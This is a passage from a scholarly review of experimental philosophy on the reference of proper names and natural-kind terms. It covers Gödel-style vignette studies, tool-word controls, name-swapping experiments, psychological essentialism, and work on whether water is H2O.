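| Tsu Ch'ung Chih: sentence that descriptivists should call true | 95% | 67% | 61% |
| Tsu Ch'ung Chih: sentence that descriptivists should call false | 84% | 69% | 83% |
| Ambiorix: sentence that descriptivists should call true | 71% | 82% | 76% |
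| Ambiorix: sentence that descriptivists should call false | 86% | 96% | 79% |

A clear majority gave causal-historical answers in ten of the 12 tool and game versions. Toorman and Haukioja argue that if the causal-historical theory is false of these words, then most or all answers to such stories are no evidence about whether it is true of names.

### How much does the comparison show?

The 2004 story did better than most of the others. Participants gave significantly more causal-historical answers when it used a name than when it used a tool or game word, and fewer than a third gave that answer about the game. The name drew the highest share of causal-historical answers in all eight comparisons based on Gödel cases, although only four of the differences were statistically significant. In the Ambiorix story, a Jonah case, the tool word drew more of these answers than the name, so Jonah stories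 fail the check more clearly than Gödel stories do.

Toorman and Haukioja reply that the tool version of the 2004 story still drew two-thirds as many causal-historical answers as the original. They infer that two-thirds of the causal-historical answers to the original cannot support Kripke's theory, which would leave only 25% of all participants whose answers do. But if 49% of people choose that answer whatever kind of word the story is about, their answers aren't evidence for descriptivism either. We should then look only at the other 51%, about half of whom gave the causal-historical answer when the word was a name. With the game version as the baseline, that share is 62%.

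The same calculation gives results from 6% to 87% for the other Gödel comparisons. This wide range casts doubt on the calculation's assumption that whatever misleads people about a tool or a game misleads just as many people about a name. If Toorman and Haukioja are right about tool and game words, the raw percentages overstate support for the causal-historical theory, but nobody can say by how much.

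The answers also varied between experiments. In the first, 54% of participants gave the causal-historical answer to the game version of the 2004 story, compared with 31% in the second. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants in the first experiment also read three other stories, which may have influenced their answers.

Some of the rewritten stories are imperfect copies too. The story about Tsu Ch'ung Chih includes an astronomer who really made the discovery, but the magnometer story mentions no other instrument that does what the students believe magnometers do. In the rewritten Super Dog Race, the false belief is that a tool or game won a contest. Winning a contest is neither a function nor a rule, so someone who thinks tool words refer by function has no reason to apply the word to the real winner. Toorman and Haukioja's own view of tool words therefore predicts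 the "causal-historical" answer to that story, so the 61% and 71% who gave it may not have been mistaken.

Toorman and Haukioja did not write a tool or game version of Devitt and Porot's production test, in which nearly everyone wrote about Tsu Ch'ung Chih as a thief. Their comparison therefore doesn't cover that result, but their suspicions still apply to it, because those participants had also just read about the theft.

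### Could tool words work like names?

Someone who trusts Gödel stories can deny that tool words differ so much from names. Toorman and Haukioja consider two versions of this defence. On the sample view, a tool word refers to whatever shares the materials or structure of the tools it was first applied to, much as "water" in Putnam's account refers to whatever is the same liquid as the local samples. On the borrowing view, someone introduces a tool word with a description, and later speakers take over its reference from earlier ones, even if their own beliefs about the tool are false.

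They tested both views on another 103 British people. To test the sample view, they described a new object that did the same job in a different way. In one story, a typical magnometer has a magnetic core wrapped in copper coils, and engineers then build an instrument that measures magnetic fields equally well using helium. Sixty percent of participants said the new instrument is a magnometer, which is not significantly more than half. For the other four words, between 78% and 98% said the word applied to the new tool or game. This is good evidence against the sample view.

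To test the borrowing view, they told participants how a word had originated. In one story, students in Thailand learn that "sheepsy" is a board game in which players try to cover the largest part of the board with their stack of sheep. Twenty years earlier, someone had introduced the word for a game in which players collect as many sheep as possible. When asked what sheepsy is, 66% of participants chose the game the students had learned about. Across six words, the share who went by the current description ranged from 64% to 96%, and it was significantly above half for all but one.

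These results are weaker evidence against the borrowing view. Words change their meaning, so a reader may conclude that two games are called sheepsy. Nothing in the story suggests that the students have made a mistake or that anyone still plays the old game, whereas the magnometers in the earlier story still exist and still measure light. Toorman and Haukioja accept that their task is not a good test of borrowing. But they argue that anyone who explains the earlier answers by borrowing must assume that participants took the narrator's correction as information about how the word began. If so, participants should have given the same kind of answer when the story told them directly how the word began, and most did not.

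In *Reference Borrowing* (2025), other researchers tested "fax machine" and "abacus" and found strong evidence against the theory that these words refer to whatever fits the participants' own descriptions. They conclude that speakers borrow the reference of tool words from other speakers. They don't extend the causal theory to the experts who introduce such a word, and think it highly plausible that those experts fix its reference by describing the tool's function and the physical features that define it.

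Toorman and Haukioja reply that if every word can be borrowed, Gödel stories no longer distinguish anything of interest. The open question would be how a borrowed word first got its reference, and a causal-historical answer is compatible with several accounts of that. Their reply seems too dismissive. According to D2, a speaker's own description settles the referent. If "magnometer" refers to instruments that measure light when a misinformed student uses it, D2 is false of tool words as well as names, and the stories would have shown something about reference, though not that names work in a special way. But if participants were only repeating the narrator, their answers don't count against D2.

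Toorman and Haukioja tested only British people, so they did not examine the East–West gap. But if the stories don't measure reference, the gap must be a difference in something else.

### Swapped names

In *Testing name swapping*, the same two researchers, Haukioja and Toorman (2025), tried a new kind of story, in which a mix-up leads people to use each of two words intending to refer to what the other originally referred to. Suppose a school confuses the records of two new girls, and from then on everyone uses each girl's name to talk about the other. A descriptivist should say that the names have swapped bearers, because everything people believe about the bearer of each name now fits the other girl. By C1, each name still refers to the girl who was first given it.

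Haukioja and Toorman used closely matched stories about proper names, words for artefacts, and words that have a definition, as "bachelor" does. Most of their Western participants thought the proper names still referred to their original bearers, but most did not think the other two kinds of word kept their original reference. The verdict on names can sound strange, as the paper's subtitle, "Is Beyoncé really famous?", suggests. If such a mix-up had happened in the singer's childhood, her fans would all be using another woman's name, and the sentence "Beyoncé is famous" might be false.

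This design passes the check that many of the earlier stories failed. If people were merely repeating the narrator, they should have done so for all three kinds of word, so a fault common to all the stories cannot explain why names came out differently. The result also counts against the borrowing view, because if people borrow tool words as they borrow names, a mix-up should affect both the same way. It is the best experimental evidence so far that Westerners treat names as Kripke described. But it comes from one set of stories, and most participants, not all, answered as Kripke's account implies. It also doesn't show whether East Asians would answer the same way.

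### The man credited with the theorem

Toorman and Haukioja did not investigate what drives people's answers to Gödel stories. Ding and Liu (2022) propose an explanation in *Kripke's Gödel case*, and if they are right, descriptivism is more popular than the 2004 study suggested. They argue that "the person who discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic" can express a brute fact (he really discovered it) or a social fact (people widely believe he did). A participant who associates "Gödel" with the social fact will choose the thief, because he is credited with the theorem. The 2004 study would score her answer as Kripkean, though she reached it through a description.

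In their first study, Ding and Liu left out the theft and told people in mainland China only that they had learned in college that Gödel proved the theorem. When asked how they regarded Gödel, 84% chose "widely believed to have discovered" the theorem over "really discovered" it. This may show only that people are cautious about things they have heard once, not that the description fixes whom they mean by "Gödel". D'Agruma (2024) points out in *Social facts, circularity and causal-historical connections in experimental semantics* that Ding and Liu also did not test whether people are less cautious when they know more about someone.

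The second study used the 2004 story and question in simplified Chinese, and 28% of participants chose the thief. In the third study, Ding and Liu kept the story but added a reason to each answer option. They excluded two people who chose a fourth option, which had only a vague reason. D'Agruma disagrees with them about how to count the most popular answer.

| John is talking about ... | Share | Ding and Liu's classification | D'Agruma's classification |
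|---|---|---|---|
| the person called "Gödel", because people widely believe he discovered the theorem | 54% | Descriptivist | Causal-historical |
| the person called "Schmidt", because he really discovered it | 31% | Descriptivist | Descriptivist |
| the person called "Gödel", because that is his real name | 15% | Causal-historical | Causal-historical |

On Ding and Liu's count, 85% of these participants are descriptivists. On D'Agruma's, 69% are on Kripke's side.

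D'Agruma revives Kripke's objection that such descriptions are circular. Ding and Liu had answered that referring to someone and attributing a theorem to him are different acts. D'Agruma replies that the circularity comes from the name. John would say his community credits "Gödel" with the theorem, and the only description attached to that name is the one we started from.

Descriptions that mention beliefs can avoid circularity. D'Agruma imagines a play with two actors, one of whom the audience thinks is performing well. People outside the theatre could use the name "Carl" to refer to him, because the spectators can see which actor they admire. But John and the people around him have never seen Gödel. Their beliefs can be about the thief only if the name "Gödel" already refers to him through its history. D'Agruma concludes that anyone who takes the social description to pick out the thief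 is relying on the causal-historical theory.

Ding and Liu had also argued that a follower of Kripke would have chosen the option about Gödel's real name. D'Agruma thinks it doesn't matter which option drew a participant's attention, because the popular answer makes sense only if names refer causally. He is right that the social description cannot fix the reference of "Gödel" for people like John. But participants may follow a rule without noticing that it is circular, so we can't infer from his argument what the 54% were thinking. A descriptivist could also choose a better description, such as "the man whom Gödel's colleagues credited with the theorem". This description isn't circular, because his colleagues knew him in person, just as the audience can see the actor.

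When Ding and Liu kept the story but changed the answer options, the share of participants who said John is talking about Gödel rose from 28% to 69%. The original descriptivist option repeated John's own belief, which may have attracted people who answered from his point of view. But the new options are also flawed, because, as D'Agruma notes, every theory of reference implies that by "Gödel" John means the person whom his community calls "Gödel". Participants may have chosen "the person called 'Gödel'" because it sounded obviously true, so neither 28% nor 69% is a safe estimate of how many agree with Kripke.

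### Changing the rival answer

Ziółkowski (2017), in *The Reference of Proper Names, Semantic Intuitions and Experimental Philosophy*, had already found shifts of this size in Jonah stories. He gave three stories to 114 native English speakers, mostly Americans. In one, the people of an African town believe that a shaman called Mapemba founded it and ended its plagues by magic. The legend grew out of the work of Ndembo, a tribal leader who had watered the crops from a river, and his name changed as people retold the story. In another, a Frenchman believes that a blind poet called Homer wrote the *Odyssey*, but it actually has no single author and goes back to tales told by Callicrates. In the third, all a schoolboy has learned about Albert Einstein is an old teacher's mistaken claim that he invented the atomic bomb.

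Ziółkowski gave three groups the same causal-historical option, that the character is talking about the real man at the origin of the belief. Only the wording of the descriptivist option differed between groups. The table gives the share who chose the causal-historical answer.

| Wording of the descriptivist option | Mapemba | Homer | Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is talking about a fictional person who does not really exist (2004 wording) | 18% | 31% | 87% |
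| He is talking about no one in particular | 63% | 32% | 68% |
| He is not referring to anyone | 84% | 46% | 84% |

The last wording comes closest to what D2 implies when nobody fits the description. Most people rejected the descriptivist answer to the Mapemba story when it was worded this way, though most had accepted the 2004 wording. The philosopher Henry Jackman had pointed out in 2009 that talking about a fictional person is not the same as failing to refer, and a follower of Kripke could also call the magical shaman fictional.

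The wording had less effect on the other two stories. The differences for Homer were not statistically significant. Ziółkowski counts the differences for Einstein as significant, but his chi-squared value of 4.94 is below the 5.99 needed for a comparison of three groups. With fewer than 40 people in each group, only the change in the Mapemba story is large enough to be clear.

The three stories also drew very different answers from the same people, although both theories treat them alike. The Einstein story may have been easier because it uses the same name for the real man and the imagined inventor, while Ndembo and Callicrates have names of their own. But this cannot be the whole explanation. The 2004 Jonah stories also gave the real man a different name and used the same descriptivist option as Ziółkowski's first version, yet about six in ten American answers were causal-historical, compared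 with fewer than two in ten for Mapemba. Magical powers may have made the shaman sound more like a fictional character.

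## Do people sort natural kinds by hidden nature or by appearance?

Kripke and Putnam thought that words such as "tiger" and "water" refer in much the same way as names do. For these words, researchers have evidence beyond stories like the Gödel case, because since the 1980s psychologists have studied how people classify animals and liquids. Most of those studies, though, are about how people decide what a thing is rather than what a word refers to.

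### A belief about things and a theory about words

Psychological essentialism is the tendency to believe that members of a kind share a hidden nature that makes them what they are. Gelman (2025), in the review *Childhood Essentialism*, calls this hidden nature a placeholder because someone can be sure that all lions have something in common inside them without knowing what it is. Gelman considers this belief a bias that misleads people even about species, since the members of a species need not share any identical inner property.

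According to the causal-historical theory, the word "tiger" refers to all animals with the same deep structure as the ones people first applied it to, whatever anyone believes about them (Devitt and Porter 2021, *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*). Kripke imagines that tigers turn out to have three legs and no stripes, and that an optical illusion has fooled everyone. He thinks "tiger" would still refer to them. He also thinks that a reptile that looked exactly like a tiger would not be one.

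Belief in hidden natures can support the causal theory because samples alone do not settle what a word covers. A glass of water is also a sample of drinks and of clear liquids, so something must determine which similarity counts. If speakers already assume that the liquid has a hidden nature, they can use "water" for whatever shares that nature and leave it to scientists to find out what it is. In *Under Pressure from the Empirical Data*, a master's thesis in philosophy, Miller (2007) argues that Kripke's and Putnam's account depends on ordinary people having this belief. If so, evidence against psychological essentialism would also be evidence against their account.

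But descriptivists can accept psychological essentialism too. Suppose people associate "tiger" with the description "animal with the same inner nature as those big striped cats". The word then refers to whatever fits that description, so it refers only to animals with that inner nature. Sorting by hidden nature therefore counts only against descriptivists who think the description is limited to looks and behaviour.

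On the causal-historical theory, speakers can also borrow a word's reference from other people, whatever they believe about hidden natures. Putnam could not pick out an elm among other trees, but he held that his word "elm" referred to elms because he had got the word from people who could. Sorting experiments do not test this kind of borrowing.

### Children and transformed animals

The psychologist Frank Keil (1989) told children about animals that someone had altered to look like something else, and asked what the animals were now. Gelman reports that by the age of four or five, children say that a porcupine made to look like a cactus is still a porcupine. By seven or eight, they also say that a raccoon cannot turn into a skunk. In similar experiments described by Miller, almost all children from the age of four said that a dog in a sheep costume was still a dog. When an injection made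 the dog grow curly fur and bleat, more than three-quarters of children aged seven and over said it was still a dog.

The costume version is easier because even someone who sorts by appearance knows that a costume comes off. The injection changes how the animal looks and sounds, so children who still call it a dog are not going by its present appearance. But they may be reasoning that it was born a dog and an injection doesn't change that, rather than thinking of its insides.

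Some theorists have therefore proposed a simpler account, the "minimal hypothesis", on which people believe that something about being a tiger causes stripes but have no further belief in an essence. Ahn et al. (2001) replied that this hypothesis is too loose to explain the main findings. On either account, children can think that an animal is a dog despite its fleece, so the disagreement matters less for a theory of reference than it might seem.

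Other tasks test what children expect of members of a kind. When children are told about a baby rabbit raised by monkeys, they predict that it will grow up to prefer carrots to bananas and to be good at hopping. They think that a blackbird shares hidden properties with a flamingo, another bird, and not with a bat that looks more like it. One child said of snakes, "Inside they're the same." Children also say that a dog without its insides is no longer a dog.

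In many of these tasks, an adult tells the child what the thing is called. When young children have to sort an unfamiliar object themselves, they mostly go by its shape. Gelman explains that sorting an ambiguous thing takes expertise that a child may lack, while the label comes from an adult whom the child trusts. This fits Putnam's view that ordinary speakers leave hard cases to experts. But it also means that we learn more from the experiments about what children infer from a word than about how they decide what it applies to.

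Gelman reports that studies find broad essentialism about animal kinds across the world, while beliefs about groups of people vary from place to place. In the United States, for instance, older children were more inclined than younger ones to think of race as a hidden nature, while in Israel they were less inclined to. She also notes that essentialist belief has several parts that need not go together. For example, learning that a trait is inborn does not lead children aged six to eight to conclude that it can't change.

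### What people call water

Most educated people can name the supposed hidden nature of water, but not that of tigers. If they use "water" for whatever consists of H2O, then the amount of H2O they think a liquid contains should predict whether they call it water. *Water Is Not H2O* (Malt, 1994) tested this prediction in four experiments with 159 undergraduates.

In the first experiment, students estimated how much H2O there is in liquids that people call water and in liquids that people call something else. They estimated that most of the waters were at most 89% H2O and that most of the other liquids were more than half H2O. They put tea at 91% and salt water at 83%, for example, so no cut-off could separate the waters from the rest. The other experiments suggested that a liquid's use, location and source also affect whether people consider it water. The last experiment, which tested what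 sentences sound acceptable, suggested that "water" may have a strict sense as well as this looser everyday one.

Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, repeated the experiments in Italian and added a group of chemists. For each list, 22 or 23 people from each group estimated the H2O content of 47 liquids. The researchers also looked up the actual H2O content of the liquids on the second list.

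| Average share of H2O | Liquids called "water" | Similar liquids with other names |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople's estimate | 69% | 51% |
| Chemists' estimate | 96% | 68% |
| Actual share | – | 76% |

Both groups thought the waters contained more H2O than the other liquids, but the laypeople's estimate for water was lower than the other liquids' actual H2O content. New groups then rated each liquid on the first list for how typical an example of water it was, or for how central it was to human life. Typicality followed centrality closely, with a correlation of 0.87 among laypeople and 0.80 among chemists, where 1 would be a perfect match. Typicality had no reliable relation to the H2O estimates in either group, though among chemists, adding those estimates to centrality slightly improved the prediction of typicality, from 65% of the variation to 67%.

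These results show that people do not decide what to call water by its percentage of H2O, but they are weaker evidence about belief in hidden natures. Someone who thinks that bottled or river water is about two-thirds H2O has learned little chemistry, but may still believe that water has an inner nature she doesn't know. The hidden nature is a placeholder, so she need not connect it with the formula. Malt said she was targeting a strong version of psychological essentialism, which does require that connection.

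The linguist Barbara Abbott defended Putnam in another way. In her view, coffee and mineral water are both water, but we call coffee "coffee" because that is more informative. Miller replies that nobody knows whether ordinary speakers, if pressed to be precise, would agree that Sprite is water. Abbott also suggested that "water" is vague about how much impurity is allowed. Miller thinks this concedes too much, because if hidden nature alone settled what "water" refers to, there would be nothing left to be vague. But it can be vague how pure a sample must be to count as water, even if it is definite that the sample must contain H2O.

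These experiments did not test that last requirement, which is the one that matters for Twin Earth. Among the Italian laypeople, even the liquid called water with the lowest estimate averaged 46% H2O. People might call a liquid water only if they think it contains a good deal of H2O, and then use its source and purpose to choose between "water" and another name. Such speakers would produce Malt's results and still agree with Putnam that a liquid made entirely of XYZ is not water.

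### Borderline members

If a hidden nature determines what belongs to a kind, one might expect membership to be all or nothing. Charles Kalish (2002) tested whether people think of it that way, in a study Miller describes in detail. Participants read about a disagreement between two experts, such as two biologists who disagree about whether an animal is a horse. They then rated from 1 to 20 whether there are partial horses, whether even a strange horse is completely a horse, and whether experts discover the boundary or decide it. For comparison, they also rated well-defined categories such as "father" and fuzzy ones such as "gift". In the table, higher scores are more essentialist.

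| Category | No partial members | Strange members are full members | Experts discover the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defined | 17 | 18 | 15 |
| Natural kinds | 12 | 12 | 12.5 |
| Fuzzy | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |

Participants disagreed a good deal about natural kinds, which the averages don't show. Only eight of the 19 participants put at least 26 of the 40 natural kinds on the essentialist side of the scale. Participants also treated the kinds differently, rating "water" and "human" as having sharp limits but not "mouse" and "fish". Their ratings for living things as a group were no more essentialist than their ratings for kinds such as "star" and "rock".

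Malt's students seemed to use the word "water" more loosely than this result would suggest. The two findings are compatible if people believe there is a fact about whether something is water but, in everyday speech, name liquids by what they are for.

Kalish also asked what experts should do about a plant that seemed to be halfway between a marigold and a dandelion. Participants were more inclined to recommend further research for natural kinds than for artefacts. But when two groups of experts classified the same thing differently, participants rated the claim that one group must be wrong at only about 10 out of 20 on average.

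An earlier study gave more support to essentialism. In *Domain differences in absolute judgments of category membership*, Diesendruck and Gelman (1999) had 42 adults rate 293 animals and artefacts. Some rated how typical each item was of its category, and others rated whether it belonged to the category. Participants tended to treat membership as more all-or-nothing than typicality for animals, but not for artefacts. They still rated a significant number of unusual animals as partial members. Diesendruck and Gelman thought participants had been cautious because they knew too little about those animals. Miller replies that this cannot explain Kalish's results, because Kalish's questions required no knowledge of particular animals.

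However, Kalish's stories may have pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Miller defends the use of disputed cases by arguing that they force people to fall back on hidden nature. But if biologists who can examine an animal's insides still disagree about whether it is a horse, a participant has good reason to think that its inner nature is unclear. A person can believe in hidden natures and allow that some animals, such as hybrids, have a mixed one. Kalish's results do cast doubt on the stronger idea that speakers leave the boundaries of their words entirely to nature, because his participants thought that experts partly decide those boundaries.

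### Ten countries

The children's studies suggest that beliefs about animals are much the same everywhere. Machery, Olivola and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about adults in *Is Identity Essentialism a Fundamental Feature of Human Cognition?*, which reports three studies with 1,723 participants. They tested identity essentialism, the belief that a thing's hidden nature determines which kind it belongs to.

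The first study covered ten countries on four continents, including the United States, Britain, Germany, Italy, Portugal, Brazil, India and Indonesia. Participants read two stories. In one, an explosion turns lemons into something like oranges. In the other, a version of the Twin Earth case, someone discovers a liquid just like water but with a different chemical structure. An essentialist should say that the altered fruits are still lemons and that the new liquid is not water.

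Machery and colleagues report that answers varied dramatically between countries. Mazzuca and colleagues summarise how some of them compared with the United States:

| Country | Lemons | Water |
|---|---|---|
| India and Indonesia | More essentialist | Less essentialist |
| Italy and Portugal | Less essentialist | – |

Indians and Indonesians were therefore more essentialist than Americans about one story and less so about the other. If some cultures had a stronger tendency to look for hidden natures, both differences should have gone in the same direction. People with more education also gave more essentialist answers, particularly about water, which suggests that at least part of the "Putnam" answer to Twin Earth comes from chemistry lessons. Putnam's argument requires people to sort by hidden nature even without knowing chemistry, since his Earth speaker of 1750 had never heard of H2O.

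In the second study, Machery and colleagues compared stories in which a thing is transformed with stories in which someone discovers that its inner nature is not what people expected. The type of story affected whether people gave the essentialist answer. This may be why the lemon and water stories produced such different patterns in the first study, since one is about a change and the other about a discovery. In the third study, the researchers changed only the wording of the question, and that too affected the answers, which fits the results of the experiments on "talking about".

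Gelman distinguishes the essentialism she studies from what she calls definitional essentialism, and cites this work as an example of the definitional kind. In her sense, people who believe in a hidden nature expect it to cause an animal's features, but need not treat it as the test for belonging to the kind. She can therefore accept the results and still say that children everywhere expect a rabbit raised by monkeys to hop. A follower of Putnam cannot accept them as easily, because his account requires speakers to treat hidden nature as what decides whether a liquid is water. The evidence from children is strong, but it is mostly about the belief that hidden nature causes features, which is too weak to support Putnam's theory. The belief that hidden nature decides membership varies with country, schooling and wording.

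### Twin Earth by degrees

Some researchers have asked people directly whether a kind word applies to a strange new sample. Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996), in *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, asked people to imagine discoveries about whole kinds, for example that cats are really robots controlled from Mars, and to judge sentences about them. According to Devitt and Porter, 58% of the answers in one experiment and 76% in another fit the causal-historical theory. Those are majorities, but defenders of the theory still have to explain the other 42% and 24%.

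In 2009, Jussi Jylkkä, Henry Railo and Jussi Haukioja tested whether people who are asked such questions see two good answers. Participants could reply "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", but only 17% did. Most picked a side, so few people seemed to be aware of two readings. People may avoid a hedged option, though, if they think a test has one right answer.

*Reports from Twin Earth* (2019) describes three more experiments, which supported some of Putnam's assumptions and conflicted with others. Ordinary speakers treated both appearance and underlying nature as central to whether a kind word applies. They were also more willing to put a new sample in the same kind the more it resembled familiar, standard samples.

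Putnam's theory does not predict this. If "water" covers whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples, a liquid's appearance should make no difference to whether it counts as water. Simple descriptivism, in which the description concerns only appearance, has the opposite problem, because it implies that underlying nature should make no difference. The results fit a theory in which many similarities count, some more than others. This resembles the weighted vote that Kripke attributed to careful descriptivists, except that inner structure would also count.

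But graded answers do not prove that reference comes in degrees. A person who thinks there is a definite answer, but is unsure what it is, will also give a middling rating to a sample that only partly resembles ordinary water. The closer the resemblance, the more confident she will be that the sample is water. Kalish's middling scores could likewise reflect either graded reference or uncertainty.

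### The catoblepas

Devitt and Porter suspected that this inconsistency came from poor methods. They had hoped that when people used a kind word themselves, they would use it as the causal-historical theory predicts, as people had done with names in Devitt and Porot's experiments. So they wrote a story like the Ambiorix one, but about an animal.

In the story, biologists in the Middle Ages described "catoblepas" as bull-like animals with scaly backs, poisonous breath, and heads so heavy that they always hung down. Historians have now found that the descriptions arose when some of those biologists saw wildebeests, which graze with their heads low, and mistook their rough manes for scales. By D2, catoblepas never existed, because nothing fits the description. On the causal-historical theory, they did exist and still do, because they are wildebeests.

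In the production test, 80 people wrote what textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas. Devitt and Porter discarded 27 answers as unclear, and the rest split almost evenly. One participant wrote that catoblepas never existed and another that they still roam Africa. The researchers then asked new groups to judge sentences.

| Task | Answers against descriptivism | Usable answers |
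|---|---|---|
| Write what textbooks should say | 57% | 53 |
| "Catoblepas were real animals that were falsely described in the Middle Ages": true or false? | 89% | 38 |
| "Catoblepas did not really exist": true or false? | 17.5% | 40 |
| Choose between the two claims | 58% | 38 |

Large majorities called each sentence true when they saw it alone, although the two sentences seem to contradict each other. A habit of agreeing with whatever one reads would explain a small part of this, but Devitt and Porot's participants had not agreed with similar sentences about names. Of the people who judged the two catoblepas sentences, 92% rated their confidence at 7 or more out of 10.

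Devitt and Porter next showed both sentences to the same 62 people, one after the other. Half contradicted themselves, all but one by calling both sentences true. Their explanations gave no sign that they had noticed a conflict. Braisby and colleagues had found similar contradictions about cats.

Devitt and Porter concluded that their own experiment was faulty. Participants had first seen the word "catoblepas" only a minute earlier, so it had no settled meaning in their language, and their answers could show only what they took the experimenter to mean by it. This is a fair worry, and the fantastic beast in the story probably made the problem worse. But "Ambiorix" was presumably as new to most of Devitt and Porot's American participants, who still answered far more consistently.

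There are two simpler explanations for the difference. One is that the animals in the story have another name, "wildebeest", while the story about the Gaulish leader gives him only the name Ambiorix. In Ziółkowski's Jonah stories, people were also more likely to call someone fictional when the real man had another name. Several of Devitt and Porter's participants wrote that the animals were real but that "catoblepas" was the wrong name for them.

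The other explanation is that many people only seemed to contradict themselves. Someone who says that catoblepas did not exist may mean that nothing like the description existed, just as Kripke allowed one to say that the Jonah of the book never existed. One participant explained both answers by writing, "The creature as described did not exist, but was an actual animal". This is a reasonable view of the story, but it doesn't show whether "catoblepas" refers to wildebeests.

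### Different words, different rules

Despite their doubts about the experiment, Devitt and Porter took the results as fairly strong evidence that both description and history help determine what words for kinds refer to. They gave up the assumption that one theory must fit all such words, and suggested that the right theory for a word depends on what people need the word for.

Biologists use "echidna", the name of a spiny Australian anteater, for a group of animals with a certain ancestry or underlying make-up. Almost no biologist thinks that having spines and eating ants makes something an echidna, so a description of its looks cannot fix the word's reference for them. Laypeople who use the word probably borrow it, along with its reference, from biologists. But biologists use "predator" for any animal that preys on others, and a description does seem to fix that word's reference.

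Devitt and Porter treat "water" and "salmon" as intermediate cases. People drink water and eat salmon, so they care about the properties that make these things useful, but they are also curious about what explains those properties. Devitt and Porter think that such a word has a single meaning that involves both the useful properties and whatever explains them, and that when the two conflict, there may be no fact about whether the word applies. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, prefer to say that "water" has two senses.

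Devitt and Porter also argue that descriptions cannot explain how every word refers. A description explains what one word refers to by using other words, as "bachelor" depends on "adult", "unmarried" and "male". Those words may have descriptions of their own, but the process has to end with words that connect more directly to things in the world. The argument shows that some words must refer at least partly through causal links, but not that "water" or "tiger" is one of them.

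Their way of dividing up the words remains a conjecture, since they tested only "catoblepas", a word nobody needs for practical purposes. The Italian ratings fit the conjecture fairly well. Laypeople rated the liquids that matter most in human life as the best examples of water. The amount of H2O made a further difference only among chemists, who need the word to explain things as well as to talk about what they drink.

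## Does the same person use both rules?

On the original Gödel story, about 55% of Western answers are causal-historical and 45% descriptivist. These figures do not show whether any one person uses both rules. When planning their study of children, Li and colleagues noted that an even split could mean that each child holds both theories, or that different children hold different ones. To find out which, researchers need several answers from each person.

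### What each explanation predicts

Suppose 100 people each read four Gödel stories, and 55% of all their answers are causal-historical. If each person always goes by the name's history or always goes by the description, 55 people would give four causal-historical answers and 45 would give none.

Perhaps everyone can understand a name in both ways. According to the ambiguity theory, a name has both a causal-historical reading and a descriptive one, and a person's answer depends on which reading occurs to her. If she kept to the reading that came to mind first, she would give the same answer every time and seem to have only one rule. Researchers could detect the other reading only by changing the setting and seeing whether her answer changed.

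On a hybrid theory, a word has a single meaning, but its history and its description both help determine its referent. Someone who follows this rule should give the same answer as long as the strengths of the two factors stay the same, and should change it as the description fits better or worse. If the two factors support different referents equally strongly, she should be unsure.

The answers could also be noise. If people answered each story by tossing a coin weighted 55 to 45, about 87 of the 100 would give a mixture of answers. Even consistent answers might not be about reference, since a participant who always repeated the narrator's words would also be consistent. Toorman and Haukioja suspect that answers to these stories never tracked reference.

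### Two answers each from 72 students

Each student in the 2004 study read only two Gödel stories, but that is enough for a rough test of whether the same person uses both rules. Machery and colleagues published only summary statistics, so the Rutgers counts given earlier and the Hong Kong counts below are this report's reconstructions.

The 31 Rutgers students had a mean score of 1.13, so they gave 35 causal-historical answers in all (35 ÷ 31 = 1.129). The only combination of scores that adds up to 35 and gives the published standard deviation of 0.88 is 14 students scoring 2, seven scoring 1 and ten scoring 0. The squared scores then add up to 63 (14 × 4 + 7 × 1). Subtracting 35² ÷ 31 and dividing by 30, one less than the number of students, gives 0.78, and the square root of that is 0.88. With 13 students on 2 and nine on 1, the standard deviation would be 0.85, and with 15 on 2 and five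 on 1 it would be 0.92. The chi-squared results are a separate check. They fit 18 causal-historical answers to one story and 17 to the other, which also add up to 35.

No set of scores from 41 students gives the published Hong Kong mean of 0.63 and standard deviation of 0.84. But if nine students scored 2, seven scored 1 and 25 scored 0, the results match the published t-test and chi-squared results. The mean and standard deviation also match if one student who scored 0 is left out. The researchers probably left one out, because their test on the Jonah stories also had one student fewer.

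The table compares these counts with what we would expect if each student's answers came from two tosses of a coin weighted to match the group's average.

| Causal-historical answers | Rutgers | Rutgers, by coin | Hong Kong | Hong Kong, by coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 14 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| One | 7 | 15 | 7 | 17 |
| None | 10 | 6 | 25 | 20 |

Guessing alone does not explain the split in either group. Coin tosses would also split the 31 Rutgers students, with about eight scoring 2, eight scoring 0 and the rest scoring 1, but 24 of them answered both stories the same way. Coin tosses would produce so few mixed scores only about twice in a thousand tries, and the Hong Kong result would be rarer still.

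It is less clear why the students were consistent. They may have had a settled rule about names, or may have understood "talking about" the same way both times. Some may have tended to pick the first option, which was the descriptivist one in both stories.

Different mixtures of people could also produce the Rutgers counts. Perhaps 59% of the students followed a causal-historical rule and 41% a descriptive one, and each of them answered against their own rule about 13% of the time. Or perhaps 17 students had a settled rule and the other 14 were guessing. Half of the guessers would have given one answer of each kind, which would account for all seven mixed scores.

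We cannot distinguish these possibilities with only two answers per person, but four would help. If everyone had a settled rule and sometimes made mistakes, about 8% of people would give two causal and two descriptive answers. If 14 in every 31 people were guessing, about 17% would.

### People who use both kinds of information

In *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference*, Genone and Lombrozo (2012) looked for both rules in the same person. They ran two experiments on words for natural kinds and for nominal kinds, whose members share a definition rather than a hidden nature. Descriptions and causal history both affected people's judgments about what the words referred to, and these judgments did not reliably differ between the two types of word.

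Genone and Lombrozo found that the same individuals relied on both descriptive and causal information. If some participants had been pure descriptivists and the rest pure followers of Kripke, each person's answers should have depended on only one kind. They therefore suggested that people's intuitions may support a hybrid theory.

This is direct evidence against the idea that there are two fixed kinds of people, but critics question whether it is evidence about reference. *Fake gnus!*, a 2021 paper critical of the ambiguity theory, interprets the experiments as being about how speakers find out which kind a word refers to, which it distinguishes from what makes the word refer to that kind. A geologist who wants to know which mineral an old word referred to would sensibly check both the old descriptions and the place the samples came from, even if the samples alone fixed the reference. Devitt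 and Porter add that Genone and Lombrozo asked for opinions about reference, and that one of the words, "tyleritis", was new to the participants.

### One word with two readings

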